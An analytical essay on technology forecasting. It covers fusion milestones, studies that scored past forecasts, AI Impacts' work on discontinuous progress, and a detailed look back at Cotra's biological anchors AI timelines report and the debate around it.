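At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. He did not say how, so this was an all-route forecast, and it was wrong. Physicists tried several kinds of magnetic trap. By the 1970s most of the money went to the tokamak, a Soviet design that holds the hot fuel in a ring. In 1976 American planners thought a demonstration power plant was possible by 1990 with the most generous funding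 they considered, but they never received that funding. In 1997 the Joint European Torus, a large tokamak in England, produced two thirds as much fusion power as its heating systems put in.

John Nuckolls and colleagues had proposed another route in 1972: compressing a pellet of fuel with lasers. They thought a pulse of about 1 kilojoule might be enough to break even. The National Ignition Facility in California, which uses this method, aimed to break even by 2012 but did not. On 5 December 2022, its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. Breaking even had taken 50 years from the proposal and about 2,000 times the energy that Nuckolls and his colleagues had estimated.

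The milestone was reached by a route other than the favorite, but one that any forecaster since 1972 could have named. Having several routes may have shortened the delay, but the milestone still came decades later than Bhabha expected.

All of this changes with the definition of the milestone:

| Fusion milestone | First reached | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A large release of energy, controlled or not | 1952 | Hydrogen bomb |
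| More energy than the fuel target or plasma receives | 2022 | Lasers |
| More energy than the whole facility uses | Not yet | |
| Commercial electricity | Not yet | |

The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot, and the fuel released about 1% as much energy. A laser power plant would also need to fire several times a second, while the facility fires about once a day at most. A tokamak may well be the first fusion device to supply electricity. If so, someone who raised her forecast of commercial fusion because of lasers would have been wrong to do so, even though lasers did reach the 2022 milestone.

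### What studies of forecasts have measured

Four well-known cases can't give a rate, but researchers have scored larger collections of forecasts. The most famous is the list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely by 2000 in a 1967 book. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) used a panel to judge that list. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored predictions that gave a year. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s publications, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions by Americans.

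| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Eight judges, on average, rated it at least a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated events, up to 20 years ahead | The event came within 30% of the forecast period, before or after the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | Four to ten experts rated, from 0 to 1, whether it had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use | Average of 0.76 |
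| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way to it | Under half |

Much of the gap between 14% and 0.76 may come from the scoring. If someone predicted in 2000 that a technology would arrive in 2020, and it arrived in 2005, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure, because their rule required the technology to arrive between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti would count it as a complete success. They also dropped vague forecasts and removed qualifications such as "if there is enough progress in a related field".

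The stricter rule penalizes early arrivals, so it bears more directly on whether forecasters expect milestones too late. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts overestimated the time needed about as often as they underestimated it. If overlooked routes regularly brought milestones forward and nothing offset them, overestimates should have been more common. The balance could mean that overlooked routes rarely matter, or that they matter a lot but unforeseen obstacles offset them. Many of these forecasts may also have covered all routes from the start.

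Kahn and Wiener clearly expected too much. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that they said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list, about twice the share that came true. According to Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, anyone who projected the past pace of change forward from 1966 would also have expected too much in materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics. This counts against raising every trend forecast to allow for unforeseen routes, since in most of these fields the trend was already too optimistic.

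Accuracy also varied by field. Albright's panel rated about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication as correct, and no more than half in any other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could extend steady trends already present in computing and communication. Those trends continued through several changes of hardware, which fits the idea that a long trend can include progress from routes nobody has thought of yet.

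Wise found that predictions of no change were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change, so assuming no change by default would have had no clear advantage in his sample. He also found that experts in a field did no better than other people.

None of these studies reports whether a milestone was reached by the route its forecaster had in mind. Some of the forecasts do not separate the milestone from the route. Kahn and Wiener's list includes cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", which is a milestone with possible routes attached. It also includes the use of nuclear explosives for mining, which is a route. The judges marked that forecast as a failure, although miners still reach the ore by other means.

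Kott and Perconti saw a similar ambiguity in their military forecasts, where a prediction could refer to a component, a complete system, or a capability provided by some unspecified system. They also said that not counting the technologies that appeared without a forecast was perhaps a far more profound limitation than any other in their study. Counting those technologies would not give r, but it would come closer than measuring the accuracy of the forecasts people did make. None of these studies measured r, on which the argument depends.

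### Sudden jumps in progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for technological progress that ran ahead of its past trend. For example, if a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by two a year, and an invention took it to 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, and such jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year.

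At that rate, the chance of a jump in a given trend within 30 years is about 3%. It would be wrong to use this as r, because a milestone can arrive five or ten years early without a 100-year jump, and many changes of route produce no jump at all. For example, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, although engineers moved from telegraph wires to optical fiber during that period.

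Not all of the ten jumps described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) came from a new route. The steamship Great Eastern, the George Washington Bridge and a German gun that shelled Paris in 1918 were mainly much larger or more extreme versions of existing things. At least five others introduced a new kind of technology: the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles and a ceramic superconductor.

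People had anticipated some of those five jumps. The Daily Mail had offered a prize for the flight, and engineers had failed several times to lay a cable before one worked for about a month in 1858. Grace argues that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the missile's jump as well. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor were surprises. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 the new material superconducted at over 90. Grace lists as an open question how often a "new kind of thing" causes a jump.

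Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them the change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, then began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year. If this pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a new route overtake an old trend should expect progress to stay faster than the old rate. Grace called it a quick observation that needed checking.

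### Surprises that leave a record

Rutherford's remark is famous because it was wrong. Scientists must have rightly dismissed many other ideas in much the same way, but few people quote those dismissals. Surprising successes are also better documented, because a route that never appeared leaves nothing to write about. Human hibernation was on Kahn and Wiener's list, and no unforeseen route has led to it. Any estimate of r should count that case as much as the discovery of fission.

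Forecasters can greatly overestimate how often another route succeeds if historians cover successes more fully than failures. Suppose the named route fails in 100 fields and another route reaches the milestone in five of them, a rate of 5%. If historians describe all five successes but only ten of the 95 failures, a forecaster who relies on their books will find five successes in 15 cases and conclude that the rate is 33%.

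AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges a similar problem. Its researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases and looked for technologies that seemed discontinuous, so their figures are at best a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives some idea of the size of the bias. It reports 12 "big" discontinuities in 50 technologies, and its author supposed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 8% of technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

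Selection can also hide new routes. Few people remember a change of method as a surprise if it keeps a trend going at its usual pace, as when computing moved from relays to tubes and then to transistors. A list of surprises would therefore overrepresent dramatic routes.

### A dataset that would give a rate

To estimate r from the past, a researcher would have to start with forecasts and follow all of them, including those that did not come true. For each forecast, she would need a milestone defined by its result, a deadline, the named route and its boundary, and the alternatives known at the time. Someone who does not know the outcome should extract these from the original document, because people who know which route succeeded can easily find hints of it in an old text. The researcher would then record which route reached the milestone first, if any did, and when it was first proposed.

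Suppose a forecaster collects 200 forecasts with 20-year deadlines. The named route reaches the milestone first in 50 cases, another route does in 20, and nobody reaches it in 130. Let r be the share of the named route's failures in which another route reaches the milestone. If the named route would have failed in all 20 cases where another route came first, r is 20/150, or 13.3%. But people often abandon a route when another succeeds first, so she can't be sure it would have failed. If it would have succeeded by the deadline in ten of those cases, r is 10/140, or 7.1%. Either way, the milestone is reached by some route in 35% of all cases.

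Even a collection of this size would leave a wide margin of error. With 20 successes in 150 independent cases, the plausible range for r is roughly 8% to 19%. If only three of the 20 came from unconceived routes, the range for those alone is under 1% to almost 6%. The cases would not really be independent, since one advance can lead to several milestones, as deep learning did in image recognition, Go and protein structure. She would also want separate figures for young and mature fields, and for milestones where the named route had stalled, which would leave few cases in each group.

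New forecasts would provide cleaner evidence than old ones. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes an American intelligence program that planned to have about 10,000 experts forecast around 1,000 scientific and technical events a year, and to score their forecasts as the events occurred. A similar program could ask each expert to name a route to a milestone and give the probability that it would be reached another way. But ForeST was scheduled to run for only two years, from June 2013 to June 2015, which is too short to test 20-year forecasts.

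## What happened to the 2020 biological anchors forecast

Few AI forecasts are as well documented as Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report. Her inputs are public, her critics wrote down what they expected instead, and there are now about six years of data on most of the quantities she guessed. A forecaster can use this record to work out why her dates came to look late and whether unforeseen research routes contributed.

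### From brains to dates

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of about every 25. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she explained that her proxy for this was a single model that would transform the economy if companies ran many copies of it. Transformative AI could arrive before anyone could afford to train such a model, because several specialized systems might have the same effect sooner.

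Older forecasts had predicted human-level AI for the date when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. Cotra thought they had underestimated how much it would cost to find the right program to run on it. She started from a colleague's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which assumes that each synapse fires about once a second and does one to ten operations each time. Human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, so she assumed a transformative model would need about ten times as many operations a second.

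The computation needed to train such a model is

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra could extrapolate the number of examples from existing models, but the length of an example was much harder to judge. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a program learning the video game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it finds out whether it has won. She called this length the effective horizon and made separate estimates for short, medium and long ones. Three other anchors came more directly from biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 summary by a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives her medians and the weight she put on each:

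| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what one brain does in growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with up to 17 minutes per example | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
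| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | | 10% |

Ajeya Cotra told AXRP that choosing the weights for the anchors was the most subjective part of the forecast. Equal weights gave a similar median but quite different probabilities for the first five or ten years. She had also reduced the weight on the cheapest possibilities, reasoning that if a transformative model cost only a million dollars, somebody would already have built one.

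To turn computation into dates, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, these rates multiply the computation effectively available by about 2.5 a year. The resulting probability of transformative AI before 2030 was about 8%, and the median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

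### What the report said about other routes

Cotra distinguished steady improvement in algorithms from breakthroughs, which might turn an impossible training problem into a feasible one. She also meant each anchor to cover more than the method she had described. The evolution anchor, for example, stood for any approach that needed around 10⁴¹ operations, including ones nobody had thought of. She thought that by the time somebody could afford a given route, somebody would plausibly have used that route or a cheaper one.

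Her figures therefore don't clearly match either p or P in the identity. The model's arithmetic describes one route, which suggests they estimate p, but she chose the weights with unknown routes in mind, which brings them closer to P. A reader who added a full r to them would count some of those routes twice.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the model had given about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, both close to her overall view at the time. She had reasons to adjust in both directions, so the allowances for other routes and for missing data must have roughly cancelled out. By August 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

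When she released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she also warned that many of its inputs were uncertain and that it might contain errors.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that nobody can graph how the computing power required for AGI falls as researchers learn more. He thought this alone was enough to ruin the forecast, even with better inputs.

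Cotra's inputs describe large neural networks. If the first AGI came from a new paradigm, it might have no counterpart to a horizon length or a parameter count, and Yudkowsky expected her estimates to be "wildly inapplicable" to it. He was also confident that a skilled designer could build a mind that used fewer operations than the brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel, while a chip can do billions of steps a second in sequence.

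This and his incentive argument, that researchers facing a slow route will look for a faster one, suggest that 2050 was too late. He gave few dates of his own, though *Biological Anchors* notes that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

Yudkowsky also found the median suspicious. Platt's Law, an old joke among futurists, is that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away, and Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people who used the same report had medians of 15 years or less. The model evidently allowed different answers, but that also means much of any answer came from the user.

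### The dispute over a soft upper bound

Cotra's defenders treated the date when it becomes affordable to train one enormous model by trial and error as a possible soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI, rather than a forecast of it. They reasoned that this method is crude, so a new paradigm could only make the date earlier. The forecaster would not need to know what the new paradigm was.

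Yudkowsky answered that this assumes the crude method works, and he suspected that language models would stall first. In December 2021 Karnofsky replied that he did not expect the exact design of GPT-3 to work either, but he considered something close to it a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the idea was tentative, but thought it was probably true rather than probably false.

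Karnofsky also thought it wrong to be confident that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, even assuming somebody had built AGI by then. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and he suspected that methods had changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress.

Readers then argued about whether even an absurdly high upper bound is informative. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the computation required lies somewhere in the next 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If she treats each as equally likely, each gets 5%, and the next four together get 20%. If the ceiling is 40 orders of magnitude away, the next four get only 10%. So the amount of computation needed to repeat evolution, which sets the ceiling, affects her near-term forecast even if nobody ever uses that much.

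An opponent objected that the amount of computation one method needs is little guide to how much another needs. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster, but a speedup of ten billion times nearly always comes from a different kind of algorithm. Neural networks might also level off at a point unrelated to evolution's total computation. The objection seems right about any particular method, but it doesn't defeat the calculation, which concerns whichever method turns out to need the least computation. However, the calculation's conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely.

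Another reader thought that data was a bigger gap than computation. Language model developers had been lucky that people had already written a huge amount of text for other reasons, but nobody knew what data would teach a system to do science. Without such data, the reader thought, the date would not even be a soft upper bound.

### Karnofsky's ranges

Karnofsky had set out his preferred use of the report a month earlier. Karnofsky contrasts it with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature and so can give a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so he used it, together with informal judgement about what was missing, to decide which probabilities a person could reasonably defend:

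| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he could sympathize with | What the model says will be affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough, if the less demanding anchors are right |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Training a model ten times the size of the brain on very long tasks |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | As much computation as all animals in history have performed |

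These ranges are so wide that events can hardly refute them. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, someone who gave it a 40% chance by 2036 will not have been badly wrong. Of the limits, the 50% ceiling for 2036 looks the least accurate now. Karnofsky doubted that a new paradigm would appear within 15 years, and for the first five he has been right, but the existing paradigm advanced faster than the model assumed.

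### Alexander's 2026 review

Scott Alexander reached that conclusion in February 2026. His *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the model's inputs with what happened between 2020 and 2025, relying on John Crox's assessment of a later version of the model. Tom Davidson published that version in 2023. It added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

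The comparison uses effective computation, which is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. The assumed figure for physical computation below follows from the other two.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

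Cotra and Davidson's biggest mistake was about algorithms. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they underestimated physical computation, partly because they didn't account for companies running each training job for longer.

A rough calculation shows how much each error matters. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ operations, about 11.5 orders of magnitude more. If effective computation grows by a factor of g each year, closing the gap takes 11.5 / log₁₀(g) years.

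| Growth in effective computation | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 29 | 2049 |
| 3.6 times (the assumed rate in Alexander's comparison) | 21 | 2041 |
| 4.7 times (only physical computation corrected) | 17 | 2037 |
| 8.3 times (only algorithms corrected) | 12 | 2032 |
| 10.7 times (both corrected) | 11 | 2031 |

This is close to the result Alexander reports. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030. The original report had given only about an 8% chance of AGI by then. The 2030 figure is still a forecast, and it assumes that growth can continue at this rate and that the anchors are about right, which nobody can test until somebody builds the system they describe. Alexander's evidence that 2030 is a better date is that many informed people now expect something similar, but they are looking at the same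 trends.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mainly on an image recognition study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower rate, halving every two to three years, because researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but not at transformative AI, and because a transformative system might need progress on several problems at once. Alexander says that later research supported the opposite adjustment, because progress is slow on easy tasks, where people have already found most of the improvements, and much faster at the frontier.

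Her caution explains only part of the error. A halving every 16 months is a gain of 1.7 times a year, still far short of 3.0. Using that rate unadjusted would have moved the rough date from 2041 to 2037, and the rest of the error came from the choice of task.

Some critics had identified the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the apparently elaborate model depended heavily on one or two inputs, and said readers should distrust its forecast for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used a single value for the rate instead of a range. A range would have put more probability on early dates without any allowance for new routes.

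### Whether test-time computation was a new paradigm

Alexander found no new paradigm of the kind he took Yudkowsky to be predicting, but he did identify two breaks in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew, and METR's time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024. He connected the second break with test-time computation, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. Models that reason at length before they reply use much more of it. He thought this change was interesting but too small to explain an error on this scale, and it affected a quantity that Cotra had not tried to measure.

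One critic replied the same month that this was exactly the kind of thing Yudkowsky had been talking about. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but the critic thought GPT-5 had probably used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4, so much of its improvement must have come from somewhere else. Developers had previously turned extra computation into ability mainly by training larger models, and now they could also let a model think for longer. The critic conceded that this did not feel like as big a change as the arrival of the transformer, but argued that it altered how ability grows with computation, which was the relationship Cotra relied on.

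A reader of the reply partly defended her, arguing that test-time computation supplied about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that the gain is hard to repeat. Long reasoning soon costs more than paying a person to do the same work, and the reinforcement learning used to train it is much less efficient than ordinary training on text and produces less general skills. If so, the new method moved the trend up without making it permanently steeper.

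The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define the named route. Test-time computation is a different route if the named one is "train one large model and use its first answer", but it is an improvement to the same route if that route is "large neural networks trained by gradient descent", like Google's better methods for superconducting machines. Cotra's broad description of what each anchor covered fits the second definition better, and the models that reason at length are still language models with the same basic design.

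Even on the narrow reading, the new method may not explain why her dates look late. No input in the table of growth rates represents test-time computation, and the rough calculation reaches 2031 without it. The figure for algorithms may include some of its effect, though, and it may be one reason people now find 2030 believable. A forecaster who has already raised p to match the recent trend shouldn't also cite reasoning models as a reason to raise r.

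### Two ways for a forecast to be too late

Alexander nevertheless gave Yudkowsky credit for his reasoning. Yudkowsky argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning paid off quickly or because somebody found a new paradigm first. Alexander wrote that it "turned out to be the first one", so the combined claim was basically right.

The two halves of that claim correspond to p and r in the identity, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Imagine two people who both thought the model's 15% probability for 2036 should be 50%. The first expected a new paradigm and left p at 15%, which requires an r of (0.50 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 41%. The second had looked into algorithms, raised p to 50% and set r to zero. If a system developed from today's language models transforms the economy in 2033, their forecasts will score equally well, but only the second person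 will have been right about the reason. If language models stalled instead, the first person would still put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 41%, while the second would put it close to zero.

Like the first person, Yudkowsky suspected that the existing type of model would stall. The faster growth of effective computation therefore counts against part of his reasoning, even though it moves the date in the direction he predicted. His more general complaint, that nobody knew how much computing power a given level of knowledge would save, holds up better, because the largest error was in that estimate.

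Six years without a new paradigm is also too little evidence to conclude that r was small. If such paradigms appeared at a rate of 1% a year, the chance of seeing none in six years would be 94%, and at 5% a year it would still be 74%. Seeing none therefore raises the odds of the lower rate relative to the higher one by a factor of only about 1.3. And if language models reach the milestone first, nobody will find out whether another route would have got there by 2050.

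The two kinds of error are not entirely distinct, because better algorithms are themselves discoveries. In 2021 one commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue thought that Cotra's rate seemed right for routine improvements but too slow if it was also meant to cover the important ideas that arrive about once a decade. A forecaster who had raised the rate for that reason would have come closer to the truth by expecting discoveries she could not name. She would have made the adjustment within p, using a measured record to decide how large it should be.

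The milestone has not been reached. The world economy is not doubling every two and a half years, and nothing that has happened by 2026 can show that a median of 2052 was wrong. So far the case against the 2020 forecast rests on measured inputs and newer forecasts. If growth in computation slows, or if language models level off and a replacement takes decades, Cotra's original date could still prove more accurate than the corrected one.
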